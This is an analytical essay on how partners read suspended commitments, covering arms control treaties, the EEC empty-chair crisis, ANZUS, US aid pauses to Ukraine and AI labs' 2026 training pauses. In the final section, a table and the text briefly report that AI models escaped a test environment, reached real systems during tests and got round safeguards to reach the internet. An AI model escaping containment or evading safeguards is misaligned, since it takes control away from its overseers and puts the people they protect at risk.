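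This was about as clear a reciprocal suspension as a government can make. It withheld what Russia had withheld, from Russia alone, and named the condition for ending it. The Russian foreign ministry called the motives for it "understandable to us". Russia knew what the allies wanted and did not want to give it, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky's trap, in which each side misreads the other's response, does not explain why the treaty failed to recover.

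The two sides also could not agree on where the trouble began. On the day of the American announcement, Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, said that the United States was responding to Russia's suspension, Russia to NATO's failure to ratify, and NATO to earlier disputes. Each side could choose the starting point that suited it, so neither had to accept that it owed amends.

Russia gave up the rest of the commitment slowly. In March 2015, a year after annexing Crimea, it left the consultative group and asked Belarus to represent it, which completed its suspension, according to TASS's *NATO disappointed with Russia's decision to suspend participation in CFE consultations* (2015). On 7 November 2023 it withdrew from the treaty. The allies announced the same day that they would suspend their own obligations because it was unacceptable for them to comply while Russia did not,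 according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). They had accepted much of this imbalance for sixteen years, but now Russia no longer had even a formal obligation. The State Department, quoted by the Arms Control Association, saw no reason to remain bound to a treaty when Russia was not.

With hindsight, the 2007 suspension was a first step towards exit. An observer at the time could not have been sure of that, and perhaps the Russian government could not either. But Russia reduced its participation a little at first and then further, as one would expect from a party that is leaving.

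### New START, 2023–26

The New START treaty, which US President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries also exchanged data and notifications and could inspect each other's bases. The treaty came into force in February 2011, and in 2021 the two governments extended it to February 2026, the only extension it allowed.

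President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty in February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused to let inspections resume. But it remained in the treaty and promised to respect the limits on weapons. Both governments also continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

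The stated reason explains refusing inspections better than it explains withholding data, because a country at war may well not want its enemy's main supplier walking around its bases. The conditions for resuming were also about other things, which makes the suspension look like a bargaining move. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Three years later, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) added that parts of the treaty had not been working satisfactorily, which presents the suspension as a response to someone else's failure. The three accounts could all be sincere, but they made it hard for Washington to know what would end the pause.

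The American response resembled NATO's in 2011 but came much faster. In March 2023 the United States withheld its twice-yearly data. On 1 June it announced that it would also stop most notifications, stop sharing technical data from its missile tests, and revoke the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these countermeasures as reversible and kept observing the limits. Four years of patience over conventional forces had achieved nothing, which may be one reason officials waited only weeks. Russian leaders had also just made clear that they wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and Washington would not do that in exchange for data.

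#### What the missing inspectors would have counted

The United States can count silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check. Without those inspections, the State Department could not be sure whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit in 2024. In January 2025 it reported that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of that year and might have gone slightly over it at times, but it had high confidence that Russia had done nothing on a large scale above the limits.

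A suspicious reader could find a possible violation in this, and a relaxed one could find near-complete compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* presents the two findings together. Without inspections and data, Washington still had some information but could no longer settle small questions, which are easy to use in a larger argument when left unsettled. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that after the treaty expired, President Donald Trump called it a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". His own State Department would have agreed if he meant Russia's refusal of inspections, but his claim went far beyond the department's findings if he meant the number of warheads.

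#### The offer to keep the limits

On 22 September 2025, with the treaty's end approaching, Putin offered to observe its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Washington never answered formally.

Whether the offer should have raised trust depends on what Russia would have given up, and each side says the other had more to gain from a race. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles if the United States ignored the offer. In her view, Russia was offering to give up something valuable. But in July 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov,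 blamed the treaty's end on Washington's readiness to use its capacity for a rapid build-up, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If he was right about that capacity, the offer mainly protected Russia and was weaker evidence of its intentions.

The reasons American officials gave for refusing concerned what the treaty left out and had little to do with inspections or trust in Putin. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said arms control had to include China, whose arsenal is growing fast. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that it bound only one of America's nuclear rivals and left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. These objections would have applied even if Russia had a perfect record.

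The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia declared both sides free of their obligations because it had received no formal reply, according to National Herald's *Russia says New START obligations no longer apply*. That week, negotiators from the two countries met in Abu Dhabi and agreed that talks were needed as soon as possible, and their armed forces restored a high-level link cut in 2021. Axios reported that the negotiators had also discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called an informal extension "hard to imagine", according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

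Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the expired nuclear treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026). *No ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with Russia on expired nuclear treaty* (2026), which appears to be a report from the Russian broadcaster RT, says that a senior State Department official then denied that Washington had made any such agreement.

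The two countries were back in roughly the position of 1960. One side had pledged not to act first, the other had made no such pledge, and there were no inspectors. In the earlier case, though, Eisenhower had promised to give warning before resuming nuclear tests.

The urgent talks did not follow. At the end of September Peskov said that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.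 China had at last joined the discussion, as Washington wanted, but it was not yet negotiating over weapons numbers.

### Lost inspection and lost restraint

In all three cases Western governments complained about secrecy and about weapons, often in the same sentence. Their actions separate the two more clearly.

| Episode | What partners could not see | What happened to the weapons | How partners responded |
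|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, up to August 1961 | Underground tests | No known Soviet tests after the first days | Suspected secret tests and weighed resuming, but held back |
| Moratorium, from September 1961 | Underground tests | More than 40 Soviet tests | Resumed testing within weeks |
| CFE, 2007–23 | Russian data and bases | Some Russian forces outside the limits | Withheld data from Russia after four years and kept the limits |
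| CFE, from November 2023 | The same | Russia no longer under any limit | Suspended their own limits |
| New START, 2023–26 | Warheads on Russian missiles | Limits kept, or exceeded slightly | Withheld data within weeks and kept the limits |

When Russia withheld information, its partners did the same. They gave up restraint only after Moscow had openly given up its own or, with New START, after the treaty had expired. The loss of inspections added to suspicion in every case, but it never by itself led the partners to abandon a limit. Five episodes involving the same few governments cannot establish a rule, and Brown's letter shows that this pattern nearly broke. If the Soviet Union had waited until the spring of 1962 to resume testing, the United States might have resumed first because of a suspicion it could neither confirm nor dismiss.

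How much a lost inspection matters also depends on what a partner can see without it. Seismographs and aircraft could detect a nuclear explosion in the open air, which is why the 1963 treaty could work without inspectors. Allied intelligence could follow Russian brigades reasonably well, and the allies tolerated four years of missing data. Secret underground tests were the hardest to detect and aroused the most suspicion, even though the Americans had no evidence of any violation after the first days.

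The absence of inspectors does not by itself provoke a reaction from partners either. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and for more than two years neither side treated this as a breach. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was withdrawing its bases from inspection, citing Western sanctions and travel restrictions. The State Department declared Russia in violation in January 2023, a month before Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. American inspectors saw no more of Russia's missiles in 2021 than in 2023, but in 2021 the pandemic was preventing both countries' inspections.

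## Three suspensions among allies

Washington distrusted Moscow before any of those inspections stopped. Allies begin with more trust, so a suspension should do less damage. By the arithmetic used for Overton, a partner's trust that starts at 0.95 is still 0.79 after one unexplained stop. But allies also make more plans that depend on each other, and a stop can upset those plans even when neither side doubts the other's goodwill.

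### France's empty chair, 1965–66

In 1965 the European Economic Community had six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Their ministers had until the end of June to agree how to pay for the common agricultural policy. France wanted the policy because it supported French farmers, but the European Commission, the Community's executive, tied the money to changes that President de Gaulle opposed. *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, lists the Commission's proposals of 31 March, which covered farm finance, the powers of the European Parliament, and giving the Community its own revenue to replace members' contributions.

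Ministers had worked through earlier farm disputes in long "marathon" sessions, and Germond (2010) treats those of December 1963 and December 1964 as crucial. On the night of 30 June 1965, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, chaired the meeting and refused to allow another marathon. He also refused a settlement covering only the money. A government that only wanted its farmers paid would probably have accepted one or the other, so France's partners had reason to suspect from the first night that it wanted more.

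Couve de Murville said at once that he would not take his seat again until France received satisfaction, according to CVCE. France's ambassador to the Community, Jean-Marc Boegner, left Brussels for home on 6 July. France also boycotted the councils of the two sister communities, for coal and steel and for atomic energy, neither of which financed farming. CVCE describes the policy as an attempt to force France's partners to act.

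France's demands then grew. At a press conference on 9 September, de Gaulle attacked the Commission's ambitions and the treaty's rule that the Council would decide many more questions by majority vote from January 1966. France had accepted that rule when it signed the treaty in 1957. De Gaulle was now asking his partners to give up part of the treaty as well as to settle the financing dispute.

Yet France kept doing much of what the treaty required, and made the tariff cut due on 1 January 1966. A government preparing to leave would have had little reason to open its market further to its partners. The cut was good evidence that France was bargaining, though it came only after six months.

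The other five still treated France as a member. They met without it, handled routine business, put off the large decisions and left its seat open. CVCE's *The empty chair crisis* records that less than three weeks after the breakdown, a senior Luxembourg official, Pierre Pescatore, was in Bonn discussing possible solutions with the West German foreign ministry. The treaty gave the five no way to expel a member, and a common market without France would have been worth much less to all of them. They conceded nothing on voting, but they did offer France a Council meeting without the Commission present.

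The five also had a date to wait for, the French presidential election in December. The largest French farmers' federation urged its members not to vote for de Gaulle. He failed to win outright in the first round, and accepted the invitation only after winning the second. Waiting worked for the five, but the NATO allies gained nothing by waiting four years after Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces. French farmers stood to lose money if the boycott went on, and they could vote. Russia was still receiving NATO's data and had no such group at home pressing it to return.

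The six met in Luxembourg in January 1966, with its prime minister, Pierre Werner, chairing, and reached a compromise on the 29th. When a member's very important interests were at stake, the Council would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that everyone could accept. France declared that in such cases the discussion would have to continue until they all agreed. The six recorded that they differed about what should happen if they failed to agree. Werner called this "an agreement on a disagreement", according to the Luxembourg EU Presidency.

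France took its seat again without winning a change to the treaty, but it gained a good deal in practice. For most of the next two decades, the Council avoided outvoting a member that claimed a vital interest, and it often kept talking until everyone agreed, which slowed its decisions. The Commission became more cautious, and its president, Walter Hallstein, left in 1967 after France opposed giving him a full new term.

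### The American suspension of ANZUS, 1986

ANZUS is the security treaty that Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed in 1951. Each party agrees to "act to meet the common danger" if another party is attacked in the Pacific. The treaty does not commit them to use military force, and it mentions neither nuclear weapons nor port visits. It also has no clause on withdrawal or suspension. In *Suspension of Treaty Relationship*, Chinkin (1990) suggests that the parties could leave the treaty so vague because they assumed they would keep wanting the same things.

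In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to make the country nuclear-free. The US Navy's policy was not to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and it could not give Lange the assurance he wanted without abandoning that policy everywhere. In late January 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer Buchanan because the government could not be sure the ship carried no nuclear weapons.

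The two governments disagreed about who had stopped doing what. New Zealand held that the treaty did not oblige it to admit nuclear ships, so it had withheld nothing it owed. An earlier Labour government had banned such visits between 1972 and 1975, and the alliance had survived. The United States held that access for its ships was essential to the alliance. It could point to statements from the last three annual ANZUS Council meetings, which all stressed access. But the 1984 meeting took place two days after the election, before Lange's government took office.

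The United States increased its pressure on New Zealand in steps. In February 1985 it withdrew from a naval exercise and reduced its defence and intelligence cooperation with New Zealand. The allies cancelled that year's Council meeting. In June 1986 George Shultz, the secretary of state, met Lange in Manila and told reporters, "We part company as friends, but we part company." That August the United States formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", according to NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie*. Chinkin thinks the United States may have intended the earlier cuts to show New Zealand the consequences of its policy, and formally suspended its obligations as a final step once the cuts had failed.

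Much of the relationship continued. The Reagan administration rejected calls in Congress for economic measures. New Zealand could still buy spare parts for its American weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*. Australia sided with Washington and promised not to pass American intelligence to New Zealand, but kept its own defence ties with the country. Lange had told New Zealanders that Australia would make up for the lost American protection. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Australian foreign minister, Bill Hayden, arrived in Wellington in December 1986 with a warning not to expect this.

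#### How each side described the other

In Manila, Lange insisted that his country was meeting its obligations to its neighbours and was merely refusing nuclear weapons. He said he could not believe the United States would stand by if someone attacked New Zealand. An American official answered that it was just as hard to imagine New Zealand closing its ports to American ships. When the formal suspension came in August, Shultz said New Zealand had decided to "renege on an essential element" of its part in the alliance.

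Each man thought the other was a friend who had misunderstood what friends owed each other, and neither was accusing the other of being untrustworthy. More evidence about motives could not have settled their disagreement. Washington adopted the phrase "a friend, but not an ally" for New Zealand, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

Each side had also expected the other to give way. New Zealand knew that the United States had accommodated Denmark and Norway, which allowed no nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime. Japan had a similar policy and avoided trouble by not asking what visiting ships carried. Chinkin thinks Washington underestimated how committed Lange's government was to its policy.

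The United States lost little directly, since only four of its naval ships had visited New Zealand in 1981 and two in 1982. Shultz was more concerned about the example, and said he would hate to see the policy spread. He wanted other allies to learn what they would lose by imposing a ban. But they could also learn that the United States would withdraw its protection from a small democracy over a few port calls. New Zealand's representative at the United Nations warned that this might damage the alliance more than anything his own country had done.

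#### The slow repair

The American condition was clear, but it depended on New Zealand changing its policy. Instead, New Zealand made the nuclear-free policy law in June 1987, and voters re-elected Labour that August. Washington seems to have hoped that a new government would reverse the ban, but by the time the conservative National Party won power in 1990, it had already promised to keep the ban.

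Polls suggest that New Zealanders grew less attached to the treaty. In a February 1985 speech quoted by Chinkin, Lange cited a poll in which 78% wanted to stay in ANZUS and 12% did not. *The United States suspends ANZUS obligations to New Zealand*, an unsourced post on an aviation forum, mentions a 1991 poll in which 54% preferred to let the treaty lapse. Even if both figures are right, the comparison is weak, because the later poll made people choose between the treaty and the ban, while the earlier one apparently did not. The Cold War had also ended by then. The International Churchill Society adds that the suspension caused little public stir because the country's only security worry for years, instability in Southeast Asia, had gone.

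Bush's cuts of September 1991 removed most of the original quarrel by taking short-range nuclear weapons off American ships, but the old arrangement did not return. New Zealand became a "major non-NATO ally" under American law in 1997, and its troops fought in Afghanistan after 2001. In November 2016 the destroyer Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years. The ban was still law, and Washington had not restored the guarantee.

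### The American pauses in aid to Ukraine, 2025

No treaty obliges the United States to defend Ukraine, but by 2025 Ukraine relied on American weapons and intelligence to fight Russia's invasion. That reliance makes the support part of a shared commitment as defined here. On 28 February President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office. Within days the United States halted military aid, which PBS News' *What to know about Trump's halt on military aid to Ukraine* (2025) described as pressure on Kyiv to accept a peace agreement. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the pause in intelligence sharing to 3 March and attributes a similar purpose to it.

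On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire. The United States said the same day that it would resume aid and intelligence sharing, according to Michigan Public (2025). This is almost exactly what one would expect of a bargaining move, since the United States had stopped two things that Ukraine valued very highly, made a demand, and resumed them within hours of Ukraine's agreement.

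The pause in July was harder to interpret. On 1 July American officials said they were halting deliveries of some weapons promised under President Biden because American stockpiles had fallen too low. A White House spokeswoman said the decision put "America's interests first", according to the Associated Press' *U.S. won't send some weapons pledged to Ukraine following a Pentagon review* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Halts Key Ukraine Weapons Deliveries Amid Russian Barrage* (2025) reported that the list included artillery shells, Patriot air defences, and Stinger and Hellfire missiles. Some shipments were already on their way.

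Trump and Zelensky spoke on 4 July, but no one announced that deliveries would resume. Three days later the Pentagon said it would send more defensive weapons at Trump's request. By 9 July some shells and guided rockets were moving again, according to Fortune (2025). No factory could have refilled the stockpiles in a week, so the shortage can't have limited deliveries as much as the announcement of the pause implied. More likely, the Pentagon and the president gave Ukraine different priority. The Atlantic Council thought the meaning of the episode was unclear and reported that Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon under secretary, had driven the decision to pause.

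A pause with no stated demand may worry a partner more than an open threat does. In March Ukraine could at least work out what would bring the aid back, but in July it had no demand to meet, and the deliveries seemed to depend on an argument inside the US government.

#### What Kyiv and the Europeans did

Ukraine's government argued that any delay in arms deliveries would encourage Russia to escalate, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. OSW also explained that Ukraine could not simply turn elsewhere, because European countries had no replacement for the PAC-3 Patriot missile and could not guarantee supplies for the French-Italian system they had already sent as an alternative.

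European governments seemed to respond quickly in March. On 4 March the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed measures that she said could mobilise close to €800 billion for defence. The same day, the parties about to govern Germany agreed to loosen the constitutional limit on borrowing for defence. On 5 March President Macron told the French that he wanted to believe the United States would stay at Europe's side, but that Europe had to be ready if it did not.

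None of these leaders could have designed such policies overnight. They had been worrying about American commitment since Trump's election, and the Oval Office quarrel had already alarmed them. The pause probably made the plans easier to justify to voters, but the dates don't show that it caused any of them. The July pause did not cause NATO's new target of spending 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035, which the allies had adopted the week before.

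The July pause may have had more influence on procurement. On 14 July Trump and NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, announced a scheme, later named the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL), under which allies would buy American weapons for Ukraine. Trump had wanted others to pay long before July, so the pause was at most one reason for the scheme. PURL gave Washington a commercial reason to keep delivering, but the allies still needed American permission for each transfer, so paying for the weapons did not give them control over delivery.

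### October 2026

The Trump administration warned in October 2026 that it might stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine and selling it weapons unless Ukraine ended its strikes on Russian energy sites, according to a CNN report relayed by The New Voice of Ukraine in *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). Trump had just agreed to let Russia sell more diesel abroad. On Sunday 11 October he announced a ceasefire covering energy targets, though neither side had confirmed one.

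That night missiles struck Kyiv before the sirens sounded. Rumours spread at once that the Americans had withheld their warning. UA.News' *Zelenskyy thanked Trump for resuming the exchange of intelligence with the U.S* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, urged people not to jump to conclusions, pointing out that partners sometimes miss launches for technical reasons. On 12 October Politico still saw no sign that Washington was acting on its threat.

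By Wednesday Ukrainian officials thought the United States was withholding intelligence. More attacks had come without warning, and SpaceX had restricted Starshield, its military satellite service, without notice. Trump denied any interruption, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026). On 18 October Zelensky said that intelligence was flowing again. His office said the gap had lasted three days, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Zelensky also said that Ukraine gets its data on Russian ballistic missile launches only from the United States.

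| Pause | What stopped | American explanation | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, about eight days | Military aid and intelligence | Pressure for a peace agreement | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| July 2025, about a week | Some promised weapons | Low stockpiles | Trump asked the Pentagon to send more |
| October 2026, about three days | Missile warnings, by Ukraine's account | Trump denied any interruption | No public explanation |

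If Ukraine's account is right, the stop in October was a violation rather than a suspension. Stopping while denying it is also a poor way to bargain, because the partner can't be sure that the stop has happened or what would end it.

The status of the weapons deliveries was no clearer. On 16 October, *US-Ukraine rift not affecting weapons* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had told NATO members that the purchase scheme was continuing uninterrupted. Three days later Zelensky complained that the Pentagon was delaying missiles that partners had already paid for. He inferred that "some political decision has been made to slow down support", according to Defense News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says US decisions on Ukraine hard to explain* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had neither refused the Patriot transfers nor completed the steps to approve them, according to a Washington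 Post report relayed by the Israeli news site Davar (2026).

In late November about 60 Patriot interceptors were still awaiting Hegseth's approval. The Lebanese channel Al-Manar (2026), relaying Russian state media, attributes this to the Financial Times and blames low American stocks after the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesman said that policy towards Ukraine had not changed. The shortage may well be real, but Kyiv had heard about shortages in July 2025 and seen deliveries resume within days.

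#### What the polls can separate

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) polled Ukrainians from 16 to 29 October. Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians doubt US protection from Russia, see Europe as reliable ally* gives the results alongside those from the spring.

| View | Spring 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US is tired and is pressing Ukraine to make concessions | 56% | 61% |
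| The US remains a reliable ally | 30% | 30% |
| The US would honour a security guarantee | 27% | 32% |
| Europe gives serious help and wants a fair peace | 64% | 69% |

These numbers hardly changed after the October episode. Each poll has a margin of error of up to four points, so a five-point change could be chance, and confidence in an American guarantee rose, if it changed at all. One explanation, which follows from Bayes' rule, is that people who already expect a partner to let them down learn little when it does. Trust in NATO had also fallen earlier, from 55% in 2025 to 44% in a survey of 18–23 September (Fakti.bg, *Ukrainians’ trust in NATO falls to 44%*, 2026). The 2025 pauses may have contributed, but so may other events in a year of war and failed negotiations.

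Trust in Ukraine's own president changed more clearly. On 8 and 9 October, 43% of Ukrainians said they trusted Zelensky, and between 10 and 16 October 57% did. *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy* (Grushetskyi, 2026) gives margins of error of 7.7 and 4.6 points for the two groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But KIIS divided the sample at the diesel deal, before the warnings stopped, and the rise reflects the whole week's pressure.

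In another October poll, 80% said Ukraine should keep striking refineries even if the United States stopped or limited its help, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainians back retaliatory strikes on Russian refineries even if US halts aid*. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted the American proposal after eight days. In October 2026 it held its fire for two or three days after Trump's announcement, then resumed the strikes while, by its own account, it was still missing warnings. Zelensky later offered to stop them for 30 days, but only in exchange for Patriot interceptors.

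### Why a short pause can have long effects

A partner learns from a pause what the other side can stop and is willing to stop, and still knows this after the pause ends. It is then more likely to suspect that a later accident was deliberate. Suppose American warnings fail to arrive in one attack out of twenty for technical reasons, and never arrive when Washington has cut them off. If Kyiv thought there was a 1% chance of a cut-off, a missed warning should raise its estimate to 17%. If Kyiv already thought the chance was 10%, because it remembered March 2025 and faced a new threat, the same missed warning should raise its estimate to 69%.

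Partners also buy protection that outlasts the fear that led them to buy it. Suppose a missed season would do Overton 30 points of damage, and a second dredger costs 2 points a year, including 0.5 to run it. Overton should buy one if it thinks the chance of a missed season is above 2/30, or about 7% a year. Netherton's letter raises Overton's estimate from 3% to 10%, so the council buys the dredger. After several good years the estimate falls to 5%, which is too low to justify buying one. But Overton already has the dredger, and running it is worthwhile as long as the chance is above about 1.7%. So Overton still needs Netherton less than before, even though its trust has largely recovered.

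Ukraine fits the first argument better than the second. It suspected a cut-off almost at once in October 2026, although the recent threat explains at least part of that. But it could not buy its own source of ballistic warnings or its own Patriots in nineteen months, and a partner with no substitute may keep depending on an ally it no longer trusts. According to Al-Manar, Ukraine's government approved an agreement in November that would let it spend part of a European loan on American weapons, a month after accusing the United States of withholding help.

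The ANZUS suspension lasted for decades, so it can't show whether a short pause has lasting effects, but it does show how partners adapt. New Zealand learned to plan without the guarantee, and by the time the United States removed the weapons from its ships, New Zealand no longer needed the old arrangement enough to change its law. Trust between the two governments recovered much more than the treaty did.

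The empty chair is the best support for the claim, since a boycott of seven months affected how the Council voted for most of two decades. It left an expectation about voting that the other members kept because each could imagine needing a veto one day. They did not always honour it. In May 1982 Britain claimed a vital interest to block an increase in farm prices while it argued for a smaller contribution to the budget. The others thought it was using the veto to bargain over the budget, and a majority that included France outvoted it.

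## How the AI developers' pauses of 2026 were read

The companies that paused training AI models in 2026 had promised each other very little, so when one of them stopped, a rival lost nothing and might even gain. Ukraine, by contrast, could point to promised weapons that had not arrived.

### What the companies had agreed

In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement about slowing AI development, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

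Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei thought this would partly need government support for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

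Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A few days later Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies could act without waiting for an exemption from competition law (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*).

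The companies therefore shared a general aim, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made matching pledges about evaluators, but no public agreement bound any of the companies to pause. Their halts in training were restraint pauses. The evaluator pledges come closer to a shared commitment, because OpenAI made its pledge in response to Anthropic's. If Anthropic dismissed its evaluators, OpenAI could fairly call that a suspension.

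### A promise that Anthropic weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, once included a public pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

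In February Anthropic took back part of a promise, which gave people who had relied on it reason to trust the company's later promises less. Nothing stopped, so this was not a pause of either kind. Anthropic had also revised the policy before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the company's 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under third-level protections without publishing everything it had promised about the fourth. The company replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth.

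The February change makes Anthropic's later delay easier to interpret, because under the old pledge an observer could not have told whether Anthropic was delaying by choice or because its policy required it. But the change also shows that a promise to stop in future gives little assurance by itself. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Only Anthropic can say when that condition is met, and it can revise this promise too.

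### The sequence of pauses

| Pause | What stopped | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Models had reached real computer systems during tests | Several weeks |
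| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got round safeguards to reach the internet | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher standard of safety | Until January at least |

Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI gave the dates in a later post, *Path to Astra*. When OpenAI paused again in September, the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

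Anthropic disclosed its long delay twice. In the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October, it stated among the risk factors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It did so to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). Its shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) presented the delay to a wider audience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

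According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said pretraining would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

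### How others responded

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and common safety standards for each new level of capability, but announced no new pause. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and cited the September pause as a decision made "at a real competitive cost".

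OpenAI also began publishing its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Only a rival that trusts such figures could use them to check whether a company has slowed down as it says.

Other leaders at OpenAI had already welcomed voluntary slowdowns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki as hoping that such slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. None of this shows how much the companies trust each other in private. Praising a rival's caution requires no sacrifice, and an executive who thought Anthropic was bluffing would still have reasons to praise it, including the regulators watching both companies and the employees who signed the July statement. OpenAI's own training schedule while Anthropic waits would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see that either.

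Governments were less welcoming, though they were responding to the September essay and not to any particular pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had paired his call for restraint with support for keeping advanced chips from China, so Beijing could reasonably see a plan that would slow Chinese companies much more than American ones.

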